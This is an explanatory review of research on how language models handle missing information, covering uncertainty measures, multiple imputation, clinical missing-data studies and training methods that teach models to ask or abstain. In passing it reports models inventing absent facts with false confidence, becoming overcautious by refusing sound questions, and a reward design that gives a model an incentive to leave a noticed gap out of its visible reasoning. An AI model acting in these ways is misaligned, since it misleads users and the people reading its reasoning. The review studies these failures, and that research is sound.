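In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing uncertainty scores work for different sources of uncertainty. They built 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. The first question in each set has a single right answer, so the only source of uncertainty is the model's knowledge. The second has several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is the first question with a key detail removed. For example, one asks for the first football club to win "all three of those tournaments" without naming the tournaments.

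They ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. On the third kind of question, a reply counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. They prompted the models to give only the answer, so the models seldom did either. A good measure therefore had to rate nearly all of these replies as uncertain. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for four of the measures, averaged over the five models.

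| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (probability close in meaning to the main answer) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

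All 16 measures of uncertainty did worse when lack of knowledge was not the only source of doubt, sometimes overstating the uncertainty and sometimes understating it. If a question has four equally good answers, a well-informed model may give each a probability of 25%, which makes a right answer look doubtful. The model may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and repeat it, so its answer looks certain without being justified.

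Stated confidence fell the furthest of these measures when several answers were acceptable, even though it comes from asking the model for its chance of being right. This weakens a possible reply from defenders of a single score, that most of the measures estimate that chance poorly and a better one might not have the problem. The results are good evidence that current scores mix up the causes, but they don't show that splitting the score would help, because Goloburda and colleagues did not test any method that splits it.

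### Supplying the missing item

Separating uncertainty by source requires a rule for what counts as a missing detail. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions. A clarified question must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. Under the third condition, if a patient's sex makes no difference to the dose, the two versions of the question count as one clarification.

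They also distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of that ambiguity a given model can act on. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may know only one of the films. To test which answers the model knows, they have it list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer those questions from scratch. An answer stays on the list if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask for clarification if several remain.

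This rule led to the right response more often than the alternatives in most tests. The method's advantage in finding the answers themselves shrank with stronger models. On AMBROSIA, asking GPT-5.5 for all plausible answers in a single prompt worked slightly better, with an F1 of 52 against the method's 49.

The rule is less suitable for input flags. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, the rule lets it answer "Scarlett Johansson" without mentioning that there is another film. A doctor would want to know about a missing creatinine value even if the model could calculate only one of the possible doses.

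A more direct test is to supply the item named as missing from an outside source and measure the uncertainty again. If the missing creatinine is the cause, supplying its real value should resolve the uncertainty, and supplying something irrelevant, such as the patient's phone number, should not. Accuracy followed this pattern in Wu and Xiao's work on company vocabulary, where only the real definitions raised it by much.

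The comparison with an irrelevant item matters because a model may become more certain merely by copying what it is given. Ahdritz and colleagues encountered this problem when they inserted a candidate answer before the prompt and checked whether the model's uncertainty fell, as it should if the question has one right answer that the model doesn't know. On LLaMA models, this test identified the model's own ignorance with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for plain entropy. It failed on Pythia models, which tended to repeat the inserted text whatever it was.

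Even a perfect version of the test would not always divide the total uncertainty cleanly between its causes. Suppose the creatinine is missing and equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.0, and the model thinks the clearance below which the dose should be reduced is equally likely to be 20 or 30. The reduced dose is right only if the creatinine is 2.0 and the threshold is 30, which has a probability of one in four, so the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Supplying either the creatinine or the threshold leaves an average of 0.50 bits and so removes 0.31. Supplying both removes all 0.81, which is 0.19 more than the two separate reductions combined, and that 0.19 can't be assigned to either cause alone.

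Hou and colleagues' formula clarifies the input first, so it would assign those 0.19 bits to the model. A formula that looked up the threshold first would assign them to the input. Once the possible repairs are listed, the uncertainty each would remove is well defined, but the division of the total between the two causes is not. A model would therefore do better to report what a blood test or a look at the label would settle than to divide its doubt into two percentages.

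## The view that uncertainty should grow with what is missing

Supporters of a third view take their standard from statistical work on incomplete data. They argue that a model may answer from incomplete material, but its answers should vary more when it has less information. A model fails this standard if it reports a clearance of 50 as firmly without a creatinine value as with one.

### Why a value is missing

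In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on the subject, illustrates Rubin's three mechanisms with a weighing scale. They apply equally well to blood tests:

- Missing completely at random: every value has the same chance of being missing. For example, a technician drops a tray of blood samples.
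- Missing at random: the chance is the same within groups that the recorded data define. For example, doctors test creatinine more often in patients over 75, and the record gives everyone's age.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on something outside the record, such as the missing value itself. For example, patients with the weakest kidneys feel too ill to travel to the clinic for the test.

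The mechanism determines what can substitute for the missing value. After the dropped tray, the other patients' results are a fair guide, and in the second case, results from patients of the same age are a fair guide. In the third, the untested patients have weaker kidneys than the tested ones, and the recorded data can't show by how much. The textbook recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or running what-if analyses. A reply that gives one enoxaparin dose for creatinine below 1.67 and another for creatinine above it is a what-if analysis for one patient.

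Doctors order tests for a reason, so an absent test can be evidence. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many of these days as those in the first. The hour of a test can also be evidence, because hospitals usually collect routine samples early in the morning and a test at another time may mean that the staff are worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of the order sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

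A blank can make a prediction more certain. Lactate, for instance, is a substance in the blood that rises in severe infection. Suppose doctors test it in half of their patients, and 30% of the tested patients and 2% of the others have a severe infection. A patient's risk is 16% if we don't know whether the test was ordered, and 2% if we know it wasn't. Uncertainty should therefore grow with the amount of relevant information that is missing rather than the number of blanks.

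### Filling the gap several times

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. If a clinic gives every untested patient a typical creatinine of 1.0, later calculations treat that guess as a measurement, and differences between the untested patients disappear. Multiple imputation, which Rubin also developed, avoids this in three steps:

1. Fill each gap with a value drawn at random from those that the recorded data make plausible, and repeat this to produce m completed datasets.
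2. Run the same calculation on each dataset.
3. Average the m results and combine their variances.

Rubin's rule for the total variance of the average is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the average variance within the completed datasets, which would exist even without missing data because the patients are only a sample. B is the variance between the m results, which comes from the missing data. The extra B/m allows for the error in averaging only m draws.

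Suppose a clinic wants the average clearance of its patients, some of whom have no creatinine value. Five completed datasets give averages of 48, 50, 52, 49 and 51, each with a variance of 4. The combined estimate is 50. The five results differ from it by −2, 0, 2, −1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by m − 1, or 4, gives B = 2.5. The total variance is then

T = 4 + (1 + 1/5) × 2.5 = 7

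The missing data account for 3 of the 7 units of variance, or about 43%. They raise the standard error, the square root of the variance, from 2.0 to about 2.6. According to *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works*, another section of the textbook, a share of about 30% is moderately large and 50% is high. Above 50%, the method used to fill the gaps affects the result more than the analysis does.

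Five imputations keep the arithmetic short, but *2.8 How many imputations?* suggests that 20 to 100 are often better. A single imputation can't reveal B, as Pan, Wei and He point out in *Differentiated Effects of Data Analyses on Between- and Within-Imputation Variances*. The clinic that assumes 1.0 for everyone would report a variance of about 4 and omit the other 3.

Statisticians call an imputation method proper if, on average, it reproduces the estimate and variance that complete data would give, and if B fully reflects the extra uncertainty from the missing values. A method can be proper under one missing-data mechanism and improper under another. If the clinic draws its imputed values from tested patients, but the sickest patients skipped the test, the true average is below 50 and a variance of 7 is too small. The spread depends on an assumption about why the data are missing, which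 the clinic has to defend.

### Language models as imputers

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) applies this standard to language models. A model that answers from incomplete material in effect fills the gap first, so several answers to the same question resemble several imputations. Van Buuren proposes that uncertainty should increase with the fraction of information missing.

He tested GPT-4o mini on 400 questions from the original SQuAD, in which the passage always contains the answer. He cut each passage from the end to give five versions, ranging from the full text to no text, and sampled ten short answers with each version. From those ten answers he calculated entropy, which measures their spread and also serves as a confidence score, and what he calls confidence, the share of the ten that gave the most common answer. The model's output never included a confidence rating.

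Entropy can change while confidence stays the same. If five of ten answers agree and the other five agree on an alternative, confidence is 50% and entropy is 0.69. If the other five all differ, confidence is still 50%, but entropy rises to 1.50.

As the passages got shorter, accuracy fell and entropy rose. Confidence fell more slowly. Van Buuren looked separately at 148 questions for which the passage clearly mattered, and on these accuracy fell to 5% while confidence was still 52%. When half of each passage remained, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, and confidence explained 19%.

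Van Buuren concludes that entropy meets the criterion and confidence fails it. The second conclusion seems too strong. He chose the 148 questions partly because the model gave the same answer every time with the full passage, so confidence on them started at 100%. It fell to 52% when text was missing, though accuracy fell much more. Entropy had a real but modest advantage over confidence.

He also proposes a resolution ratio, the share of the original uncertainty that the supplied text removes:

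resolution ratio = (entropy without the text − entropy with it) / entropy without the text

He sets the ratio to 0 if the text increases entropy or if the entropy was already 0. For the question "What was the theme of Super Bowl 50?", the model's answers had an entropy of about 1.33 without the passage and 0 with it, so the ratio is 1. Across the full sample, the whole passage resolved 81% of the uncertainty.

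The most troubling cases are those in which the model's answer never varied. Asked without the passage what "AFC" stands for, it kept giving the Asian football body, although the passage was about the American Football Conference. Van Buuren calls this pattern biased, and it covered 41 of the 400 questions. In another 54, the model gave the right answer every time from memory. Entropy without the passage is about zero in both groups, so the ratio can't distinguish them. For the AFC question, the ratio would indicate that the passage resolved nothing, even though it corrected the model's answer.

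The analogy with multiple imputation also has limits. Text answers have no variance, so van Buuren uses entropy in place of B. He doesn't estimate W, so he can't calculate an equivalent of the 43% in the clinic example. He tested one small model and one way of removing text, and he leaves Rubin's three mechanisms to later work.

### Telling the model which tests are absent

In hospital records, doctors' decisions determine much of what is missing. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, tested whether language models can use what is missing to make predictions. They asked ten models, from Qwen3 8B to GPT-5, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, stay more than seven days, or return within 30 days of leaving. The models received up to 29 laboratory results for each of 5,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records.

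The researchers wrote the prompts in four ways. Two did not mention absent tests, which is the usual practice, and two listed each absent test as "not measured during observation window". One of each pair also included an instruction to reason about why tests might be missing.

A simple statistical model trained on the same patients predicted better and was better calibrated when its inputs included which tests were absent. Eight of the ten inputs with the most weight in its predictions of death recorded that an item was missing. The individual weights are hard to interpret because one blood sample often supplies several results, but the pattern of missing items clearly held information.

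The language models used it inconsistently. With GPT-OSS 20B, all three changes to the prompt improved predictions of a long stay but made predictions of death worse. The instruction to reason about absent tests raised the calibration error of Qwen3 14B by more than half. Larger models tended to benefit more, but with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant. Results on records from a second hospital were similar.

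Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that information about which tests are absent can't make an ideal predictor worse on average. The losses must therefore come from the models, which either lacked the relevant medical knowledge or failed to apply it.

In one sample reply, GPT-OSS 20B assessed a 42-year-old patient whose record had no lactate result. It reasoned that the doctors had not suspected severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and put the chance of a long stay at 30%. This reasoning is sensible if nobody ordered the test, but falsely reassuring if the laboratory's computer lost the result. The model can't tell which happened from a record that simply leaves lactate out.

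### Removing facts from medical questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct clinical test of the view. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini delete the most important fact from each of about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's uncertainty by how many options it needed to keep so that the right one would be among them 90% of the time. Deleting the fact enlarged the set of options kept only a little, on average. Adding an option to abstain enlarged it more, though part of that increase may have come from having one more option to include.

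People then reviewed 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a doctor would decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen models in this part of the study abstained on five of the 38, or 13%.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found a clearer response in a small pilot. GPT-4.1 nano had to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer's disease or depression, and state its confidence. Across 135 trials, its average confidence fell, as it should, from 81% when the description was clear to 77% when the signs conflicted and 71% when details such as memory tests were missing. In the hardest of the conflicting cases, however, the model was right 44% of the time while its confidence averaged 73%.

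In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) reached a bleaker conclusion using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings of increasing strength, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. In a second test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". All figures in the table are percentages.

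| Model | Confidence, original question | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence (80% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 69.1 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 15.6 | 82.8 |
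| Mistral 7B | 98.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 23.8 | 76.0 |

The last two columns are for the test with the right option removed. The two small open models became more confident in that test, which is a plain failure. GPT-5 rarely chose "insufficient information", but its confidence fell by 12 points.

However, neither test removed any facts about the patient. The warnings left each question as answerable as before, and accuracy hardly changed, so it was reasonable for the models to remain confident. In the second test, the fault was that the list of options omitted the right answer. A model that could identify that answer could detect the omission, but it could abstain only by falsely reporting a lack of information.

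Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, avoided this problem in tests of newer models. In the first test, he replaced the right option in US licensing exam questions with "None of the other answers is correct". In the second, he deleted the description of the patient and added an option for not having enough information. On 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a medical answer in 8% to 16% of cases in the first test and 9% to 22% in the second. The instructions mentioned that such options might be right, so these rates are probably close to the lowest the models can achieve.

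The same models gave a medical answer to questions from the Indian exams 86% to 92% of the time after Afrasyab deleted the description. He attributes this to the questions being short and often answerable without the description. This is another reason to measure missing information by its effect on the answer rather than by the amount of text removed.

He also cut the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Models from other companies judged the replies and found that Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer without acknowledging the gap in 8% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. These rates may be too low. In a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians found 52% appropriate, while the four judge models approved 66% to 84%.

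### Spread does not name the gap

A doctor can't tell from a wide spread what to do next, any more than from a single confidence score, even if the model meets the standard perfectly. Suppose the 80-year-old's record gives his creatinine as 1.0 but omits his weight. Plausible weights of 48 kg and 72 kg give clearances of 40 and 60. If the record instead gives his weight as 60 kg but omits his creatinine, plausible values of 1.25 and 0.83 also give clearances of 40 and 60. The spread is the same in both cases, but the doctor needs to weigh him in the first and order a blood test in the second.

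Statisticians can see which fields are blank before they fill them, and they have to choose a method for filling them, so others can question their assumptions. A language model fills the gap and produces the answer in one step, and the value it assumed may never appear in the output. When recommending a dose, one model might treat an untested patient as healthy because nobody ordered a test, while another might assume that the patient resembles those who were tested. A reader who sees only the dose can't tell whether the model made an assumption, or which one.

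*ClinTraceBench* (2026) measures how often models fill gaps in this way. It includes 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record doesn't state, so the right reply is always that the information is insufficient. Four models answered anyway between 0.6% and 12% of the time when given only the latest visit, and between 9% and 30% when given the full record. The fact was missing in both cases, but more surrounding text made the models more likely to supply it. About 54% of the genuine errors with the full record were invented values.

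The missing-data view is more useful if the spread of answers is used to check what the model writes. If the answers vary widely but the model flags nothing, something it hasn't mentioned may be affecting the result, and the system can withhold the answer. If the model flags a missing creatinine but recommends the full dose in all ten samples, the dose may not depend on creatinine, or the model may be assuming the same value each time. Entering a creatinine of 1.0 and then 2.0 would show which, because the dose should change only if the model had been assuming a value.

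The resolution ratio also quantifies the test of supplying the item that a flag names, by measuring how much of the uncertainty the item resolves. If adding the creatinine result reduces the entropy of the recommended doses from 0.69 to 0.07, it has resolved 90% of the uncertainty. If entropy falls only to 0.62, the ratio is 10%, and most of the uncertainty has another cause.

A wide spread is a good reason to question an unflagged answer, but a narrow one is weak evidence that the input was complete, since the answers about the AFC were unanimous but wrong.

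## The view that models should be trained to say what is missing

A fourth group of researchers would train models to report what is missing, because neither a confidence score nor a spread of answers identifies it. They argue that models often detect a gap while reasoning but answer anyway, so training should build the habit of reporting it.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, give an example of the habit they want to break. The task is to divide an integer by 3 and by 5 and add the two remainders, but the problem contains no information about the integer. A model without their training added up every possible remainder, miscalculated the total as 15 (it is 13), and gave 15 again when told that it was wrong.

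Supporters blame ordinary training, in which every problem has an answer and only answers earn a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this kind of reinforcement learning made models worse at abstaining, and that larger models were no better at it than smaller ones. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding Qwen3 8B only for right answers raised its accuracy on school maths from 84% to 94%. But its score for handling problems with a missing premise, a fact that the answer depends on, fell from 23 to 9 out of 100. The damage isn't universal, since Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3 to 6 under the same training.

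### Judging before solving

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Judge-Then-Solve, a method in which the model must decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what the question gives and asks for, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and ends with a one-word verdict that ordinary code could also read. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and explain why. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

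The model first learns this layout from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning follows, on mainly mathematical questions, some of which lack a premise. GPT-4o grades eight replies to each question against one another. The reward has four parts:

reward = format + consistency + task + length

- Format is 1 if the reply follows the layout and 0 otherwise.
- Consistency is 1 if the final reply matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.
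- Task is 1 for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a sound one correctly, 0 for any wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. It counts only if the reply has earned both of the previous points.
- Length lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and applies only to failures. It favours short failures on incomplete questions and long ones on sound questions.

In one of the paper's examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and wants to know how many slices are left. The question omits how many slices there were to begin with. Three possible replies would score as follows.

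| Reply | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "unanswerable"; explains that the number of slices is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdict "answerable"; assumes 12 slices and answers 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 2 |
| Verdict "unanswerable"; answers 3 anyway | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |

The lowest score goes to a model that detects that information is missing but proceeds anyway, which is the failure the method is meant to correct.

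On a sound question, a right answer earns 3, a wrong one about 2 and an abstention 1. These numbers imply a threshold for flagging. Suppose the model puts the chance that a question is incomplete at q, and would answer a sound version correctly with probability r. Without the length term, abstaining earns 1 + 2q on average and answering earns 2 + (1 − q)r, so abstaining pays only when

q > (1 + r) / (2 + r)

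If r is 0.9, the model should flag a gap only when it is at least 66% sure there is one. That is reasonable for homework. In the kidney case, a wrong dose does far more harm than a blood test, so a hospital would want a much lower threshold and would have to change the weights to get it.

Gu and colleagues measure success with Abstention@Detection, the share of replies noting a gap that go on to abstain:

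Abstention@Detection = replies that note the gap and abstain / replies that note the gap

They calculate it by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate, because all 200 abstentions checked had noted the gap. The table gives their results on incomplete questions, in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B: noted gap | Abstained | Abstention@Detection | Qwen3 30B: noted gap | Abstained | Abstention@Detection |
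|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Prompt to check for gaps first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, task reward only | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

The near-perfect Abstention@Detection score is less impressive than it looks, because the layout requires the model to stop once it has written "unanswerable". The measure also ignores gaps the model misses, so a model that noticed only one gap in a hundred and reported it would score 100%.

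The detection columns show that Judge-Then-Solve training helped Qwen3 detect no more gaps than a simple prompt did. Its whole advantage came from getting the model to act on the gaps it detected, as supporters of this view would expect. The DeepSeek model also detected many more gaps with the training than with the prompt, so there the training changed more than whether the model reported them. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

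### Asking for the premise and carrying on

A doctor who learns that a creatinine value is missing can usually get it, whereas an abstention ends the conversation. Qiu and colleagues' method, GRIL, trains models to report missing information over up to four turns. At each turn, the model either attempts a solution or says it lacks information. If a premise is missing and the model says so, the training program supplies it. If the model tries to solve the incomplete problem, the program replies that the answer is wrong. Training also penalizes the model for requesting information when the problem is complete.

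To make the incomplete problems, the researchers delete one sentence containing a number from a maths problem and have a language model check that the rest is unsolvable. They mix these equally with complete problems. The reward for an incomplete problem is

reward = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)

where n is the number of turns the model uses before it asks, and the basic rewards for asking and solving are both set to 1. A model that asks at once and then solves the problem earns 1. One failed attempt before asking reduces that to 0.85. Asking at once and then getting the answer wrong earns 0.3, and never asking earns nothing.

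Without further training, Qwen2.5 1.5B recognised 5% of the incomplete problems and eventually solved 2%. A prompt warning that information might be missing raised these figures to 46% and 21%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, raised them to 65% and 32%, and GRIL raised them to 91% and 62%. With Qwen2.5 3B, the fine-tuned model recognised slightly more gaps than the GRIL-trained model (90% against 88%) but solved fewer problems (63% against 74%). Much of GRIL's benefit for the 3B model evidently came from teaching it to use the missing premise well once it was supplied.

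The training does not check whether the model has correctly identified what is missing. The program detects a request by the fixed phrase "insufficient information" and then supplies the correct sentence, whatever the model asked for. A model could ask for the patient's weight, receive his creatinine instead, and still earn full marks. In a hospital, a doctor following that request would weigh the patient and still not know the dose.

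### Grading the kinds of reply

Tong and colleagues object to treating every abstention alike. Their method, ACA-RL (for ask, condition, abstain), sorts replies to an incomplete problem into five kinds and gives each a fixed reward. Their benchmark scores replies on the same scale, converted to 0–100. The last column applies the scheme to the 80-year-old whose record has no creatinine.

| Kind of reply | Reward | Benchmark score | Example |
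|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the premise | 1.0 | 100 | "What is his creatinine?" |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 | "His clearance is 50 divided by his creatinine." |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 | "The dose can't be determined." |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 | "Assuming a creatinine of 1.0, give the full dose." |
| Invents the premise silently | −1.0 | 0 | "His clearance is 50. Give the full dose." |

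The ranking is sensible, but the scheme gives each reply only one label. The best reply in the kidney case includes both a request for a test and the dose for each result, so a model that gives both gets no extra credit.

The training data come from maths problems with known solutions. A language model identifies which conditions each step of the solution depends on, picks one that matters, and makes it faulty. For example, it might remove a number, make a relation vague, or narrow a definition. One altered problem defines an operation only for whole numbers below 10, then asks for its value at 11. The model then rewrites each altered problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter discards any that are still solvable. On 556 problems that people had labelled, the filter was right 93% of the time. The process produced 120,000 training problems. The benchmark is a separate set of 274 problems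 that people checked.

Qwen3 8B scored 52 after ACA-RL, compared with 49 after simpler training that rewarded only "I don't know" on incomplete problems. Qwen3 14B scored 57 against 49, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 against 51. A model that abstained on every problem would score 50, so the two 8B models did little better. Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased slowly, which suggests that a model learns to refuse long before it learns to ask for what is missing or answer conditionally. Tong and colleagues caution that the training and the benchmark use the same five categories, so the scores partly measure how well the models learned the marking scheme.

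### Stopping once the gap is found

Models often go on reasoning at length after noting that something is missing. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, penalise this directly. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

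When a question is incomplete, the model should abstain. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10, then stops and abstains, scores 1. If it continues to sentence 40, it scores 0.625 for abstaining and 0.125 for answering.

Under this formula, a model that was going to guess anyway would score higher by leaving the gap out of its reasoning, because reasoning that never mentions a gap incurs no length penalty and an unsupported answer then earns 0.5. The models' abstention improved overall, so this evidently did not become their main strategy, but the incentive is a concern for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning.

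The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mix of 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. But the paper's title overstates the role of efficiency, because two comparison rewards, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy with a plain length penalty, also improved abstention. On AbstentionBench, the smaller models caught 77% of most kinds of unanswerable question after the efficiency training, up from 69%, but 85% after training for accuracy alone.

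The efficiency reward seems to make the model less prone to calling answerable questions unanswerable. On the answerable questions in the same categories, accuracy stayed at 72% with the efficiency reward and fell to 69% with the accuracy reward. The difference was larger on subjective questions and those with false premises. There, the model caught more of the unanswerable questions with the accuracy reward (73%, against 61% with the efficiency reward), but its accuracy on the answerable ones was lower (56%, against 66%).

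### Rewarding questions that uncover hidden facts

The methods so far mostly use puzzles with one right answer. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as planning a term of maths lessons. They gave the model the goal and the background facts but hid the recommended procedure and the required contents of the document. The model could put up to five questions to a second language model, which played the user and had access to the hidden text.

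Each question received a reward of 1 if the simulated user would cite at least one hidden sentence in answering it, and 0 otherwise. This method comes closest of the five to rewarding a model for identifying what is actually missing, because a question about something already known receives 0.

GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge checked it against the hidden requirements. Documents based on questions from Qwen2.5 7B met 50% of the requirements before training and 65% after. Training the model to imitate synthetic conversations lowered the figure to 46%. Three people compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini, an OpenAI model. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. However, they judged how inspiring the questions would be in a brainstorming session, not how well they would find a missing fact.

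Some of the questions also suggest that the model learned what pleases a simulated user. When a teacher wanted help with a maths plan, the model asked how to create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to the pupils' engagement, which is the task the teacher had given it. A simulated user with the procedure in front of it can easily answer by quoting a hidden sentence, but a real teacher might reasonably give up.

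### What happens to sound questions

A model that flags every question will catch every missing premise, so results on sound questions matter as much as those above. The table's rows come from different tests, so they shouldn't be compared.

| Method and model | Right answers to sound questions, before and after | Sound questions falsely flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 92% → about 80% | 0% → 7.6% |
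| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3 30B | 98% → about 88% | 0% → 5.3% |
| GRIL, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52% → 70% | about 2.2% → 3.5% |
| GRIL, Qwen2.5 3B | 77% → 84% | about 2.5% → 1.7% |
| ACA-RL, Qwen3 8B (compared with rewarding right answers only) | 94% → 92% | not reported |
| Efficient reasoning, average of four models | 3 points lower | 18.4% after training (Qwen3 4B only) |
| Rewards for questions, Qwen2.5 7B | no sound tasks | no sound tasks |

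Gu and colleagues describe the drop in correctness under Judge-Then-Solve as mild, from 91.8% to 86.8% in the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% in Qwen3. But these rates appear to leave out questions the model declined. One intermediate version of Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of the sound questions yet had a correct rate of 89.0%, which would be impossible if declined questions were counted. Multiplying each rate by the share of sound questions answered gives the lower figures in the table.

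Compared with the prompt, Judge-Then-Solve training raised Qwen3's rate of abstention on incomplete questions by about 7 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on complete ones by about 4. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the training is better than the prompt only when more than about 40% of questions lack a premise. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold is about 20%. Both thresholds would be lower for questions about drug doses, because recommending a dose without the necessary information is worse than asking an unnecessary question.

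GRIL has the best record. Qiu and colleagues think learning to look for missing information made the models read more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the models got practice at solving maths problems, since half the training problems were complete and solving them was rewarded. A comparison with models trained only on the complete problems would separate the two explanations.

GRIL's false-flag rates come from a test in which half the problems were incomplete. On that test, 96% of the smaller model's flags were correct. Real inputs may be incomplete much less often. If only 5% were, the same model would raise 43 true flags and 33 false ones per thousand inputs, so more than 40% of its flags would be wrong.

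How cautious a model becomes depends heavily on the training mix. In a smaller experiment by Tong and colleagues, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the model's score on their benchmark from 28 to 53 but lowered its score on school maths from 92% to 82%. Their main experiments used 30%. On two broader tests of sound questions, ACA-RL matched ordinary training on one and scored about 2 points lower on the other.

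Models can become too cautious even without rewards for huge numbers of questions or refusals. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) points out that a model earns its reward on an incomplete input just by abstaining, whereas on a sound input it must accept the input and then also answer correctly. Training therefore drifts towards abstention when difficult but answerable examples are scarce. The paper's remedy is to add irrelevant documents to inputs that contain the answer. In the kidney case, the model would train on records where the creatinine is present but buried in unrelated notes.

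### Checking the input or recognising a deletion

A program made most of these training problems by damaging complete ones. The main objection to this approach is that a model may learn to recognise traces of the damage. A problem that mentions "the same integer" without introducing one looks odd, and so does a word problem with too few numbers. Real gaps often leave no such trace. For example, a patient's record still reads normally if nobody ordered a creatinine test.

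Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that deleting sentences may leave artefacts, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic gaps may not capture the messier omissions of real users. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that fine-tuning directly on a popular set of damaged maths problems, which gives "I don't know" as the answer without any reasoning, would teach a model the cruder shortcut of saying it every time.

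One experiment supports the objection. Tong and colleagues trained the same model on equal amounts of data from three sources. The model scored only 15 on their benchmark after training on problems in the style of Treecut, a generator that removes one link from a chain of calculations. It scored 47 after training on data with five kinds of damage, and 52 after training on their own data. Learning one kind of deletion evidently did little to help the model with the others. Their own data had an advantage, since the same process produced the benchmark, but the model trained on it also scored 52 on a separate set of unanswerable maths problems annotated by people, against 9 after ordinary training. Training on varied damage therefore seems to teach a more general skill, at least within maths.

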